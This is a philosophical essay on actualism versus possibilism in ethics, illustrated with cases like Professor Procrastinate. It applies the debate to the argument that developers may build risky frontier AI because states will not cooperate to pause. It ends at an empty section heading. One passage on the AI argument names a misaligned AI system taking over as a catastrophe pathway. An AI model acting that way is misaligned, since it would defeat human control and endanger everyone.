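# Actualism and possibilism about what others will do, and the case for building risky AI

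## The question and the case of Professor Procrastinate

Actualism and possibilism are rival views in ethics about whether a person's own future failings affect what she ought to do now. Actualists hold that what she ought to do depends on what would actually happen if she acted, including any wrong she would later freely do. Possibilists hold that she ought to do whatever is part of the best course of action she could carry out, whether or not she would follow through. Philosophers have debated these views since around 1970, mostly using small examples about weddings and unwritten reviews. The debate also bears on the argument that a company may keep developing dangerous AI because governments and rival companies will not agree to stop.

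### The case

The standard example is Professor Procrastinate, which Holly Goldman (later Holly Smith) introduced in 1978. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), someone asks the professor to review a paper that a graduate student will soon give as a job talk. If she agrees and does the review, the student gets a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student goes to someone else, gets mediocre comments and ends up with a second-rate offer. If she agrees but doesn't do the review, the student gets no offer at all. The professor can do any of these things, but if she agrees, she will in fact freely fail to do the review. Should she agree?

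Actualists say no. If Procrastinate agrees, the student will end up with nothing, and if she declines, the student will get a second-rate offer, so she ought to decline. Possibilists say yes. The best thing Procrastinate can do is agree and do the review, which she cannot do without agreeing, and nothing prevents her except herself. As Baker puts the possibilist's point in *Knowing Yourself*, Procrastinate has "a vice, not a compulsion". The two sides agree about the facts and about which outcome is best, and neither thinks it fine to agree and then do nothing.

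According to PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, actualism and possibilism conflict whenever an agent could do something well, do it badly or not do it at all, and would in fact do it badly. Doing it well must be the best of the three options and doing it badly the worst. Its example is a man called Gifre with a bag of cookies. Eating one and stopping would be best, but if he starts he will finish the bag and make himself sick. Resolving now to stop after one would not help, because he would change his mind once he had tasted it. This matters because if a resolution made today were enough to get the professor's review written, an actualist could tell him to make it and agree to write the review, and there would be little left to argue about.

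Cohen and Timmerman, in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, assign numbers to a case with the same structure. Alice is invited to her ex-partner's wedding. Going and staying sober would produce +20 units of happiness, going and drinking would produce −20, and declining and going home to work on a paper would produce +15. She could stay sober, but if she accepted she would drink. The actualist therefore values accepting at −20 and tells her to decline, while the possibilist values it at +20, because she could stay sober, and tells her to accept.

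### Could, would and ought

An act-set is a series of acts, at one or more times, assessed together as a single option. "Agree and do the review" is an act-set, and so is "decline". With that term in hand, the standard definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy come to this:

- Possibilism: an agent ought to do an act at a given time if and only if she can do it then and it is part of the best act-set she can perform from that time until the last moment at which she can act.
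- Actualism: an agent ought to do an act at a given time if and only if she can do it then and what would happen if she did it is better than what would happen if she did anything else open to her at that time.

The possibilist ranks whole courses of action, which can in principle extend over the rest of a person's life, and judges a single act by the course it belongs to. The actualist, in this simple version, ranks acts directly by what would follow if the agent did each one.

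To do that ranking, the actualist needs a counterfactual of freedom, a statement of what an agent would freely do in certain circumstances, such as "If Procrastinate agreed, she would not do the review." The circumstances have to be fully described, because added detail can change the answer. Perhaps she would not do the review if she agreed, but might do it if she agreed and the student then sat in her office until she had finished. Philosophers in this debate usually write as if there were a definite fact about what the agent would do, but the problem does not depend on that assumption. Baker notes that it is enough for the agent to know that her own bad conduct is extremely probable.

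It is harder to say what Procrastinate could do than what she would do. Actualists can accept that she is able to do the review. She can agree to do it, and once she has agreed she can do it, so in one sense she can do both. Goldman at first used roughly this sense of ability, on which an agent can do something later if there is a chain of steps leading to it, each of which she will be able to take when its time comes. By 1978 Goldman preferred a stricter sense, on which an agent is able now to do something later only if she would do it, given that she now wanted to. Procrastinate has the first ability but may well lack the second, since she could want today to do the review and still not do it next week. Actualists and possibilists can both accept all of this. They disagree, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, about which of the things she can do count as relevant options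 when we ask what she ought to do.

"Ought" is also ambiguous. An agent's objective obligation depends on all the morally relevant facts, including ones she does not know. Her subjective obligation depends on what she believes, or on what her evidence supports. The literature mostly discusses objective obligation, though the same problem arises for both. Baker stipulates that the professor knows every relevant fact and reasons perfectly about them, so that the two obligations coincide. In practice, nobody is in that position. A company that wonders whether foreign governments would sign a treaty has to rely on a forecast that may be wrong.

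### Where the debate came from

The problem grew out of Hector-Neri Castañeda's 1968 argument that utilitarianism contradicts itself. He assumed that someone who ought to do both A and B ought to do each of them, and he took utilitarians to say that one ought to do an act if and only if it brings about more net good than any alternative. Suppose the best thing a teacher can do on a warm day is to open the classroom window and shut the door. Then the teacher ought to do each, so each must bring about more good than the other, which is impossible. Lars Bergström answered that the two acts are not alternatives, since the teacher can do both. Dag Prawitz and Fred Westphal answered by attaching a time to each act and comparing it only with other acts at that time. They also held that an act is permissible if and only if it belongs to the best set of acts available, a view later called possibilism.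 In 1972 Harold Zellner showed that adding times does not remove the contradiction, because the first step of the best plan may be a bad act at its own time if the agent would not go on to take the second. For example, a lecturer could drive to campus and teach, but would skip his class once he got there. Goldman and Jordan Howard Sobel then independently produced the first actualist theories. Goldman introduced the professor example in 1978, and in 1986 Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's "Oughts, Options, and Actualism" replaced the student's paper with a friend's new book.

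*The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes a passage from Jackson and Pargetter's paper that separates evaluating options from selecting the set of options to evaluate. This distinction will matter for the argument about AI. Actualism, as they understand it, is the view that we should evaluate each option by what the agent would do if she took it. It does not by itself remove any option from the set.

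This has an odd consequence, which they accept. Procrastinate ought to decline rather than agree, but she also ought to agree and write the review rather than do what she would otherwise do. She cannot do both. They reply, in a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), that she can still do everything she ought to do. If she did agree and write the review, it would no longer be true that she would fail to write it after agreeing, so the reason to decline would no longer apply. Goldman and Sobel built their versions of actualism to avoid such pairs of obligations.

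Metaphysics has a different debate of the same name. Actualists in that debate hold that everything that exists is actual, while possibilists hold that there are also merely possible things, such as a sister someone never had. Taking a side in it doesn't commit a person to either side of the ethical debate.

The ethical dispute arises for any moral theory on which good results give an agent at least some reason to act, not only for utilitarianism. Most of the literature assumes that the right act is the one with the best results, but only for convenience.

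### The argument about AI

Call it "building" when a company or state develops AI at the frontier and itself thinks that this carries a real risk of catastrophe. One common defense of building appeals to what other people will do. People tend to offer it in pieces, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Imposing a risk of catastrophe on others is wrong if a less risky alternative is available.
2. International cooperation to stop would be less risky than building.
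3. States and companies will not cooperate to stop.
4. So international cooperation to stop is not an available alternative.
5. So the fact that cooperation would be less risky is no objection to building.

The conclusion removes only one objection. It leaves open whether some other alternative, such as one developer stopping alone, would also be less risky. If it would, premise 1 applies again.

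Premise 1 is a fairly ordinary thought about risk. A driver who speeds through a crowded street to get an injured man to hospital does wrong if an empty road would have been just as fast. If there is no other road, that objection no longer applies. Critics of the AI companies start from a similar premise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, writes that anyone building a thing that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to continue.

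*Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports premise 2. It argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, could cause a catastrophe in several credible and largely independent ways. For instance, a misaligned system might take over, or people might misuse a system that does what they tell it. Solving the technical problem of alignment would remove only the first danger, and a racing developer puts winning ahead of reducing risk. This is good evidence that racing is more dangerous than not racing. It is weaker evidence about a developer who builds slowly and carefully, though such a developer would presumably still concede that there would be less risk of this kind if everyone had stopped.

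Premise 3 is a forecast, and people dispute it. *Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a proposed agreement between the United States and China. It reports that the proposal's designers find it plausible that China would consent, partly because China is behind and an enforced tie would suit it. *The Selfish Moratorium*, by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, describes a game-theoretic analysis by Roussel and colleagues in which a moratorium on superintelligence serves a state's own interest under certain conditions. The Chair grants that whether those conditions hold today is a separate question.

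The people who make the forecast do not always word it the same way. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay he published in November as head of the AI company Anthropic, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Early the next month, as Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported, he said he would support a pause if it were global and verifiable and included China. The Chinese outlet DoNews carried a fuller account: in 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停*, Amodei says that such a pause is very unlikely, and a lasting one more unlikely still, but that the parties should try for it. "Infeasible" suggests that a pause is not among the options. "Very unlikely, but try" suggests that it is. (Amodei has other reasons for building, including the benefits he expects from AI and his belief that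 it can be made safe, so his position does not stand or fall with this one argument.)

Step 4 infers which alternatives are available from premise 3, which is about what states and companies will do. The gap in this inference is easy to see in the professor's case. By the same reasoning, she will not do the review, so doing it is not an available alternative, so the fact that her review would have been better for the student is no objection to her declining. A possibilist rejects this reasoning because the professor could do the review, which makes it an available alternative.

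An actualist who follows Jackson and Pargetter should not accept the argument as it stands either, although he agrees that she ought to decline. He reaches that conclusion by judging "agree" by what would happen if she agreed, without having to claim that she can't write the review. The matching argument about AI would drop step 4 and judge each of a developer's options by what would happen if the developer took it, including other people's refusals. This argument is more demanding because it requires some view of what rivals would do if the developer stopped or supported an agreement.

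There are two ways to repair step 4. The first is to strengthen premise 3 from "will not" to "cannot". The step then follows, but anyone using this repair must show that cooperation is impossible. The second is to adopt something like Goldman's stricter sense of ability, on which an outcome is an option for an agent only if she could bring it about by what she now wants or intends. A lone developer then has a fair case because, unlike in the professor's example, the refusals are other people's, and no company can sign a treaty on China's behalf. The governments that would have to agree could not so easily make this argument about their own refusal. Even for the company, a forecast that states will not agree is not enough, because the repair requires that they would still not agree whatever the company now set out to do.

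## The arguments for actualism and for possibilism

### The definitions applied

Actualists and possibilists rank Professor Procrastinate's three options in the same order. Suppose that agreeing and reviewing is worth 10, declining is worth 6, and agreeing without reviewing is worth 0. The two sides disagree about what value to assign to the act of agreeing.

The definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy amount to two ways of scoring an act φ that an agent can do at a given time:

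- Possibilist score: the value of the best act-set that includes φ and that the agent can perform from then on.
- Actualist score: the value of what would in fact happen if the agent did φ.

On both views, an agent ought to do φ if and only if φ scores higher than every alternative at that time. Possibilists score agreeing at 10, because it belongs to an act-set worth 10. Actualists score it at 0, because Procrastinate would not do the review if she agreed. Both score declining at 6, so possibilism implies that she ought to agree and actualism implies that she ought to decline. If she does agree, her only remaining options are reviewing, worth 10 on both views, and not reviewing, worth 0, so both views then imply that she ought to do the review.

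Fred Feldman, a possibilist, put the view in terms of possible worlds in his 1986 book *Doing the Best We Can*. Roughly, a world is accessible to an agent at a time if she can still bring it about then. Feldman held that an agent ought to see to it that p if and only if p is true in some world accessible to her, and p is not false in any accessible world at least as good as that one. To simplify, suppose Procrastinate has three accessible worlds. She agrees in the best of them and no other is as good, so she ought to agree. This result does not depend on which world would come about if she agreed.

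Zimmerman (1996), in *Actualism and possibilism*, likewise concludes that Rick, who could review a book on time but wouldn't, ought to accept the invitation. Zimmerman grants that his opponents also think people should do their best, but they are impressed by the fact that Rick would do better if he declined than if he accepted. Zimmerman ranks options by what he calls deontic value rather than by how good their outcomes are, so that people who reject consequentialism (the view that only results make acts right or wrong) can accept his possibilism too. In a 2006 version, he ranked options by a kind of expected value, which takes risk into account.

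### The worst-outcome objection

The most common argument against possibilism is that doing what it requires can bring about the worst result available. Procrastinate agrees, as the possibilist says she should, and the student ends up with no job. That result may be tolerable, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a worse one. Suppose that nothing Procrastinate could intend today would get the review written, and that the student would commit suicide if left with no offers. Possibilists say Procrastinate still ought to agree. Cohen and Timmerman's handbook chapter makes a similar change to the case of Alice, the wedding guest who would drink if she went. In their version, she would then drive home drunk and kill three pedestrians. The possibilist still tells her to accept, however many people she would kill, because the possibilist score doesn't depend on what she would do.

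Patricia Greenspan and Zimmerman reply by separating unconditional from conditional obligations. Procrastinate has an unconditional obligation to agree, since agreeing is part of the best she can do. But she may also have a conditional obligation to decline, given that she won't do the review. This gives the possibilist something sensible to tell a person who is sure to fail. However, if Procrastinate could infer from the conditional obligation and the fact that she won't do the review that she simply ought to decline, she would have one obligation to agree and another to decline. To avoid that, the possibilist has to keep the obligation to decline conditional, and so must tell a professor who asks what to do today that she unconditionally ought to agree, with the warning that she ought to decline if she won't do the review.

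Woodard, in *What's wrong with possibilism*, offers possibilists another reply before arguing against them. Smith could accept an invitation to help at a charity event, but if he accepted he wouldn't help. If he accepts and doesn't help, the possibilist can say he has done something wrong, because he ought to have accepted and helped. So his future failure does matter morally, even if it doesn't affect whether he should accept. Woodard thinks this reply is good but not good enough. He gives a case in which only Smith's own interests are at stake. Smith could buy a plane ticket and board the plane, but if he bought the ticket he wouldn't board. It's hard to believe that this has no bearing on whether he should buy it. Woodard argues that if Smith's future failure affects what it is prudent for him to do, it should also affect what he morally ought to do, unless someone can explain why prudence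 and morality differ here.

Zimmerman denies that the two kinds of case differ. In later work, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that what matters in both is what the agent can control. Smith can board the plane, so he ought to buy the ticket and board. This view is consistent, but it implies that Smith ought to buy a ticket he won't use. People's intuitions about prudential cases are at best mixed, so this objection may be weaker than Woodard thinks.

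Woodard's other argument relies less on intuitions about cases. It assumes that what a person ought to do depends on her reasons for action, and it distinguishes two kinds. What he calls a-reasons depend on what the agent would go on to do. Smith has an a-reason to decline if his accepting would leave the charity without a helper. P-reasons depend on what the agent could best go on to do. Smith has a p-reason to accept just because accepting is part of the best pattern of action open to him. Actualists deny that there are p-reasons, and possibilists deny that there are a-reasons. Woodard does not settle whether there are p-reasons, but he thinks it much more plausible to deny them than to deny a-reasons. Much of the point of acting is to cause other things to happen, and he sees no good reason to ignore an effect just because it is one's own later act.

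This seems to be the most damaging argument against strict possibilism, because it doesn't depend on a disaster. Someone with possibilist sympathies could accept it and hold that both kinds of reason exist. But she would then have to admit that a bad enough forecast can determine what Smith should do, which means giving up possibilism as defined above.

### What an adviser should say

Suppose Procrastinate asks a friend who knows her well whether to agree. The friend should surely tell her to decline. Actualists argue that if this is the right advice, then Procrastinate ought to decline.

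Possibilists agree that the friend ought to advise Procrastinate to decline, but deny that it follows that he ought to decline. The friend, like everyone else, ought to do the best she can. She can't make Procrastinate write the review, so the best she can do is get him to decline. She therefore ought to tell him "you ought to decline", even though it's false. Feldman's example is a child who always does the opposite of what we tell him. If hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, we shouldn't tell him to turn right, but he still ought to. *Portmore on Possibilism* (2009), a blog post by the philosopher Richard Chappell, quotes a similar reply from Douglas Portmore, who says that what we ought to do depends on the best that we can do, and what the professor ought to do depends on the best that he can do.

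Feldman's example shows that good advice can be false, but it depends on a trick. We say "left" because we want the child to go right, whereas Procrastinate's friend says "decline" because she wants Procrastinate to decline. Chappell therefore replies by setting advice aside and considering what a benevolent spectator would prefer. Anyone who knew the professor's habits would be exasperated to see the invitation accepted.

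The possibilist can explain the exasperation, though. The spectator would most like Procrastinate to agree and do the review, and dislikes "agree" only because she knows Procrastinate won't do it. Both sides already think that failure is bad. The spectator's preference for declining follows from that, so it adds little independent support for actualism. The two sides still disagree about whether Procrastinate should treat her own later failure as a fixed fact, as the spectator has to. Portmore says she should not, because unlike the spectator she can control what she'll do if she accepts. Chappell answers that Procrastinate will control it later but doesn't control it now, when she has to decide.

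### Agree and review, but don't agree

Jackson and Pargetter (1986), in *Oughts, options, and actualism*, hold that no ethical theory should make it impossible for someone to do everything she ought to do, but their own theory comes close to doing that. They apply the actualist score to whole sets of acts as well as to single acts, and on their theory what someone ought to do depends on which options are being compared.

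If the options are "agree" and "decline", they score 0 and 6, so Procrastinate ought to decline. If the options are "agree and review", "agree and don't review" and "decline", they score 10, 0 and 6, so she ought to agree and review. That option scores 10 even though she won't take it, because the student would get the first-rate offer if she did. So Procrastinate ought to agree and review, but it is not true that she ought to agree.

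This breaks the principle that "ought" distributes over "and", which most people would take for granted. In symbols, O(A and B) implies O(A) and O(B). For example, someone who ought to wash and dry the dishes ought to wash them. Jackson and Pargetter reject the principle. They think incompatible obligations are a problem only if they arise from the same set of alternatives, which never happens on their theory.

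Their other defense is that the obligation to decline would lapse if Procrastinate did agree and write the review. As Chappell argues in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations*, this works only if there is a definite fact about what she would do. Suppose instead that she is only overwhelmingly likely to fail, but she agrees and writes the review anyway. She was still overwhelmingly likely to fail when she agreed, so the reason to decline applied the whole time, and she has violated an obligation by doing the best thing she could do. This looks like a serious gap in the theory, since outside philosophers' examples, forecasts of what someone will do are nearly always probabilistic.

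Chappell would fill the gap by denying that anyone is obligated to perform a sequence of acts. He argues that people have reasons only for individual acts, so Procrastinate ought to decline. On his view, agreeing and then writing the review would be a desirable way of failing in that obligation. Procrastinate then has one clear instruction, but Chappell rejects the part of Jackson and Pargetter's theory that possibilists could accept.

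Another problem with denying the principle is that Procrastinate can no longer work out her first step from the plan she ought to carry out. She ought to carry out a plan that begins with agreeing, but she also ought not to agree, so she needs to know which "ought" to act on. *How to Be an Actualist and Blame People* (Timmerman and Swenson 2019) reports Jackson's 2014 answer that at any moment an agent can only be sure of acting on the "ought" that concerns whether to do something right then. Timmerman and Swenson object that someone who follows this guidance will violate the other "ought" whenever the two conflict. They also describe cases in which an agent could make sure now of carrying out the whole plan. It would be strange to put the single act first in such a case, since carrying out the plan would satisfy all her obligations.

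Letting the answer depend on the options compared also causes the lumping problem. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man could go to work, gamble at home or kill someone at home. If he didn't gamble, he would kill someone. On this view, if the options are gambling and not gambling, he ought to gamble, although he could have gone to work. Jackson and Pargetter can reply that, out of all three options, he ought to go to work. In *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute*, Chappell treats the rest of this disagreement as semantic, because everyone agrees that working is better than gambling and gambling is better than killing. That seems right about the gambler, but it doesn't settle Procrastinate's case, where the two sides agree on the ranking of the three act-sets and still disagree about whether she should take the first step.

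Goldman's 1976 theory avoids all this by working forward in time. The agent first finds which of the acts open to her now would be followed by the best outcome. Then, supposing that she does it, she applies the same test to the next act. Procrastinate ought to decline, and then to do whatever is best after declining. She never considers "agree and review" as a whole, because the test has already ruled out agreeing. Her obligations therefore never conflict, but she also has no obligation of any kind to review the paper, which is what possibilists object to.

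### The excuse objection

Possibilists complain that actualism lets people off too easily. Procrastinate escapes a duty to help the student only because she would shirk it if she took it on. An honest and diligent colleague in the same position would have the duty.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a worse case, in which a murderer can refrain from killing anyone today and tomorrow. If he kills no one today, he will kill ten people tomorrow. If he kills one person today, he will kill no one tomorrow. Goldman's theory implies that he ought to kill someone today, and it has no other verdict about today. Jackson and Pargetter can at least add that he violates an obligation to kill no one on either day.

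Actualists reply that it would be worse to ignore the ten deaths. Chappell adds that actualism does not imply that people should give in to their vices. In Portmore's example, Angry Tony will later beat his son to a pulp unless he lets off steam now by slapping a woman called Valerie. Portmore finds it absurd to say that Tony ought to slap her when he could refrain from hitting anyone. Chappell answers that it depends on what Tony can do now. If he could now resolve to change, and the resolution would work, an actualist will tell him to do that, because it is the present option with the best result. The actualist recommends the slap only if nothing else Tony could do now would protect his son.

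In the comments under *Portmore on Possibilism*, Portmore asked whether Tony, if he could make the resolution but knows he won't, should conclude that he ought to hit Valerie. Chappell said no. Hitting her is better than doing nothing, but reforming and hitting no one is better still, and Tony can do that. This is a good answer, and the objection now applies to far fewer cases. The hard ones are those in which a person can do nothing now to prevent his later wrongdoing, although he will be free to refrain when the time comes. Possibilists say that actualism still excuses him too easily, while actualists can reply that he has no better option in the decision he faces today.

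### The objection from control

Cohen and Timmerman (2016), in *Actualism Has Control Issues*, turn the same unease into a more precise argument. In their first example, Chad has invited his friend Brandi to his gig at a local bar. It would be best if she went and was supportive. But she detests his music, and if she went, she would get irritated and fail to support him, which would hurt him deeply and be worse than if she had stayed away. The actualist says she should decline, even though she could easily decide to go and, once there, easily decide to be supportive.

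The argument uses a sadistic doctor, Suzy, and her patient, Sid. Two shots of a complete cure, one now and one later, would give Sid a long and happy life. Two shots of a partial cure would give him half as many years. Any other combination would kill him. Suzy has the same control over every combination. She is in fact about to give him nothing, and he will die. She would finish the partial cure if she started it, but if she started the complete cure, she would withhold the second shot and Sid would die.

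The actualist says that Suzy ought to start the partial cure. Cohen and Timmerman point out that this treats two facts about her differently. She is about to give Sid no shot at all, but the actualist says she ought to give him one anyway. She would also withhold the second shot of the complete cure, and the actualist takes this as a reason why she need not give the first. Cohen and Timmerman call a statement about what she would do next an early counterfactual, and a statement about what she would do after that a late one. If she has the same control over both acts, why should her bad will cancel a duty in the late case but not in the early one?

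An actualist can answer that only the late counterfactual bears on the results of her next act. It makes starting the complete cure a bad option, while the fact that she is about to do nothing doesn't make any option better or worse. Cohen and Timmerman accept that this distinction is principled but deny that it is morally relevant. A person who thinks that only members of her own species matter morally also has a principle. They compare the case of Dexter, a killer in a room with three innocent people. If he refrained from killing Vince, he would kill the other two. A simple actualist has to say that he ought to kill Vince, and can give a systematic reason. But Dexter has just as much control over sparing all three.

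This objection works well against simple actualism, but only because the case stipulates equal control. Suppose instead that Suzy can decide now whether to give the first shot, but will withhold the second shot of the complete cure whatever she now intends. Possibilists still tell her to start the complete cure, which Cohen and Timmerman find counterintuitive. They propose revising actualism so that a forecast of an agent's conduct counts only when her present intentions cannot determine that conduct, a condition close to the one securitists use. In the standard version of Procrastinate's case, no resolution she makes today would get the review written. So actualists must revise their theory to meet the objection, but they need not tell her to agree to write it.

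### The logic of obligation

Feldman's formula shows why possibilists can keep the principle that "ought" distributes over "and". Suppose Procrastinate ought to agree and review. Then she does both in some accessible world and in every accessible world at least as good as that one. She agrees in all of those worlds, so the formula also implies that she ought to agree. The same reasoning supports the more general principle that if someone ought to do one thing, and doing it entails doing another, then she ought to do the other.

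Possibilist obligations are also more stable over time. In their handbook chapter, Cohen and Timmerman change Alice's case so that, if she stayed home, she could work on her paper (worth 15) but would play video games (worth 5). If she went to the wedding, she would drink (worth −20). Declining and playing games is the best of the courses she would actually follow, so they argue that an actualist should say, when the invitation comes, that she ought to play games that night. She declines and goes home, as she should. Now she can start on the paper, which is better, so she ought to do that instead. Her obligation has reversed even though she has done nothing wrong. Jacob Ross named this the nonratifiability problem. Cohen and Timmerman think it is more serious than most actualists suppose, because a rational person who foresaw the reversal could not sincerely decide to play the games.

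Woodard thinks that philosophers should be wary of intuitions about the logic of "ought". A logic of obligation must not distort people's reasons, just as a logic of belief must not distort the evidence. If a person's later failings affect her reasons, the distribution principle is false, however natural it sounds. The principle therefore supports possibilism only for someone who is more sure of the principle than of the actualist verdict in the disaster cases. It also counts mainly against Jackson and Pargetter's version of actualism, since Goldman had already found a version that avoids conflicting obligations.

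### Blame under actualism

The excuse objection is partly about blame. Most people would accept that a person is blameless if she does something she believes is permissible, for the right reasons and no wrong ones. Timmerman and Swenson show that this principle creates a problem for actualists.

One of their examples is Gabi, who has $500. If she keeps it until tomorrow, she could use it to save three lives, but she would buy herself a tablet instead, whatever she intends today. Knowing this, she buys the tablet today to avoid doing wrong tomorrow. The actualist has to say that buying it tomorrow would be wrong but buying it today is permissible. So Gabi seems blameless, although the three people die either way. Another example is Tammy, who has caught a stray cat. If she let it go, she would later catch it again and torture it for ten minutes. She can prevent this by torturing it for five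 minutes now, and she does. Suppose torturing the cat now horrifies her, while she would have enjoyed it later. Then she has done what the actualist says she ought to do, for good reasons and despite her horror, so she almost seems to deserve praise.

Jackson and Pargetter's theory can avoid this problem. Tammy ought to torture the cat for five minutes rather than do what she would otherwise do, but she also ought not to torture it at all. She violates the second obligation, so the principle doesn't imply that she is blameless. But this may leave the actualist with the possibilist's account of blame, as well as the problem of conflicting obligations.

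Timmerman and Swenson also suggest tracing blame back to earlier choices. Suppose Daisy has promised to go to a party on Saturday, but on Friday she takes a drug to make herself forget the promise. On Saturday, having forgotten it, she plays golf instead. Many people think she is to blame for missing the party because she was to blame for taking the drug. In the same way, if Gabi became selfish through years of selfish choices, she can be to blame for buying the tablet today. If she had no part in forming her character, the actualist has to call her blameless. Timmerman and Swenson admit that this still feels somewhat wrong, but they think it is much easier to accept than calling her blameless if she had made herself selfish.

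Blame for outcomes needs separate treatment. Suppose John sees a child drowning and is too lazy to try to help. Unknown to him, if he had started swimming, he would have remembered an appointment and freely turned back. He seems to be to blame for the child's death. In another version, sharks would have killed him before he reached the child, and he seems to be to blame only for not trying. Yet jumping in would not have saved the child in either version. Timmerman and Swenson propose that a person who meets the usual knowledge condition is to blame for a bad outcome if two further conditions hold. First, there was a series of acts that would have prevented the outcome. Second, by his own lights, he ought to have taken the first step, and then each later step once he had taken the ones before it. John could have completed such a series in the first version but not in the one with sharks. They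 deny that this borrows too much from possibilism, though it does seem to borrow something, since it judges John by what he could have gone on to do. An actualist can still consistently use that standard for blame while using forecasts to decide what people should do.

Possibilists also have a problem with blame. Larry believes that tomorrow he can either give $500 to save three lives or spend it on himself. He also believes that he will give it only if he spends tonight reading essays by Peter Singer, a philosopher known for arguing that people should give more to charity, although he could give it without reading them. He hates philosophy and loves video games, and his playing would give his opponents a little pleasure. The best he could do is play games tonight and give the money tomorrow. So a possibilist says that Larry ought to play games tonight, and Larry plays because it is right.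 Surely he is to blame for risking three lives. A possibilist who agrees must say either that Larry would be to blame whether he played or read, or that he is to blame for doing right and would have been blameless for doing wrong. Timmerman and Swenson conclude that the two views have comparable problems with blame. If so, blame is not a good reason to choose possibilism over actualism.

### Control over one's own later acts

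Woodard explains that possibilists consider how the agent herself could best respond to her present act, but how other people actually would respond to it. If Smith's plan needs help that Jones could give but wouldn't, an ordinary possibilist takes Jones's refusal into account, just as an actualist does. Several arguments for possibilism depend on this difference between the agent and other people.

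The control objection clearly depends on the same agent controlling both choices. Suppose a nurse, rather than Suzy, would give the second shot, and would withhold it if Suzy started the complete cure. Suzy no longer has the same control over both shots, so she can't be accused of treating like cases differently when she takes the nurse's refusal as given. The excuse objection also loses much of its force, because Suzy would not be escaping a duty through a fault of her own. The distribution principle doesn't cover the nurse either. It holds that if an agent ought to do something, that agent ought to do each part of it, and the second shot is no longer one of Suzy's acts. Tracing blame to past choices works for Gabi because she made those choices herself.

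The worst-outcome objection and the argument from advice do not depend on who will fail. Sid still dies if Suzy starts the complete cure and the nurse withholds the second shot, and a friend who foresaw this would advise Suzy to use the partial cure. Actualism should therefore be easier to defend when the later conduct is someone else's.

Some moral theories consider what other people could do. Rule consequentialists, for example, hold that people should follow the best set of rules, which can require someone to do her part even if others won't do theirs. But Woodard notes that the leading versions make exceptions when following the rules would lead to disaster. He leaves open whether a pattern of action that includes other people's acts can give someone a p-reason to do her own part, and whether those other people must be willing to cooperate. If such a pattern can, Suzy has some reason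 to start the complete cure even though she can't control the nurse. She would still have to weigh that reason against the fact that Sid would die.

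## Views between actualism and possibilism

In the standard case, Professor Procrastinate is an unreliable professor, who wouldn't write the review no matter what she resolved today. But she might instead be an unwilling professor, who would write it if she firmly resolved to today but won't make that resolution. If she agreed, she would be making a promise she meant to break. Both professors should decline according to simple actualism and agree according to possibilism. It seems odd to treat them alike, and several compromise views start from the difference between them.

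### Securitism

Douglas Portmore introduced securitism in his 2011 book *Commonsense Consequentialism*. It is the view that only courses of action an agent can now make sure of, by what she now intends, count as her options. In *What Are Our Options?* he calls these courses "scrupulously securable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his full definition, which is long. Roughly, an agent can secure a course of action at a given time if there is some intention, together with some background beliefs and desires, that meets these conditions:

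1. If she had that intention and those attitudes, she would carry out the course of action.
2. She is capable of having them.
3. She would have them if she knew all the relevant facts and responded to them exactly as she should.

She doesn't have to intend the whole course of action. A new graduate student may be able to secure a PhD even though she can't yet intend to write about an idea she hasn't studied. The third condition rules out some ways of getting oneself to act. Suppose that at 2 pm the only way a man can make sure he eats a healthy dinner at 6 pm is to believe, irrationally, that his life depends on it. Then he can't secure the healthy dinner in Portmore's sense, and at 2 pm he has no obligation to eat it.

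Securitists rank the securable courses as wholes, and hold that a single act is permissible if and only if it is part of a permissible course. The unwilling professor can secure the best course, worth 10 on the earlier numbers, so she ought to agree and do the review. The best course the unreliable professor can secure is declining, worth 6, so she ought to decline. Neither professor has the conflicting obligations that she would have on Jackson and Pargetter's theory.

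Goldman's 1978 example of a driver in a tunnel shows why a forecast should stop counting when the agent can control whether it comes true. Jones is behind a slow truck. Changing lanes is illegal and would disrupt traffic, and the disruption would be worse if she didn't accelerate. If she accelerated without changing lanes, she would hit the truck. She is in fact about to change lanes without accelerating. If we take the lane change as given, she ought to accelerate. If we take her speed as given, she ought to stay in her lane. But if she followed both pieces of advice, she would hit the truck. Goldman concluded that we should compare complete ways of driving, without holding fixed what the agent is freely doing at the moment we are assessing. The best way is to stay in lane at the same speed.

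Portmore's *Acts, Attitudes, and Rational Control* applies the same reasoning to intentions. Dr. Singh can cure her patient by injecting one drug with each hand. Either drug alone would kill him, and if she injects neither, he will live with a painful condition that nobody can cure later. She is his jilted lover and is about to form the intention to kill him with a single drug. If we hold that intention fixed, she should not inject the first drug. Portmore thinks we shouldn't hold it fixed, because she has as much control over her intention as over her hands, and he therefore concludes that she ought to inject both drugs.

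He calls this later theory "rationalist possibilism", even though it descends from securitism, which Vessel (2015) classes as actualism in *Against Securitism, the New Breed of Actualism in Consequentialist Thought*. Vessel reports that Portmore thought securitism might count as a kind of possibilism with a new account of which courses are available. I don't think much depends on the label.

An agent can also secure a course of action by means other than willpower. Immerman, in *Does Ought Imply Ought Ought?*, suggests that Procrastinate might promise to give a large sum to a charity she loathes if she fails to write the review. If that would work, she ought to accept the invitation and also ought to make sure the review gets written. If nothing would work, it isn't true that she ought to write it. Portmore's definition allows this, since Procrastinate need only intend some step that would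 lead to the review. Immerman's argument doesn't depend on consequentialism, so someone who rejects Portmore's wider theory could still accept it.

### Vessel's objections

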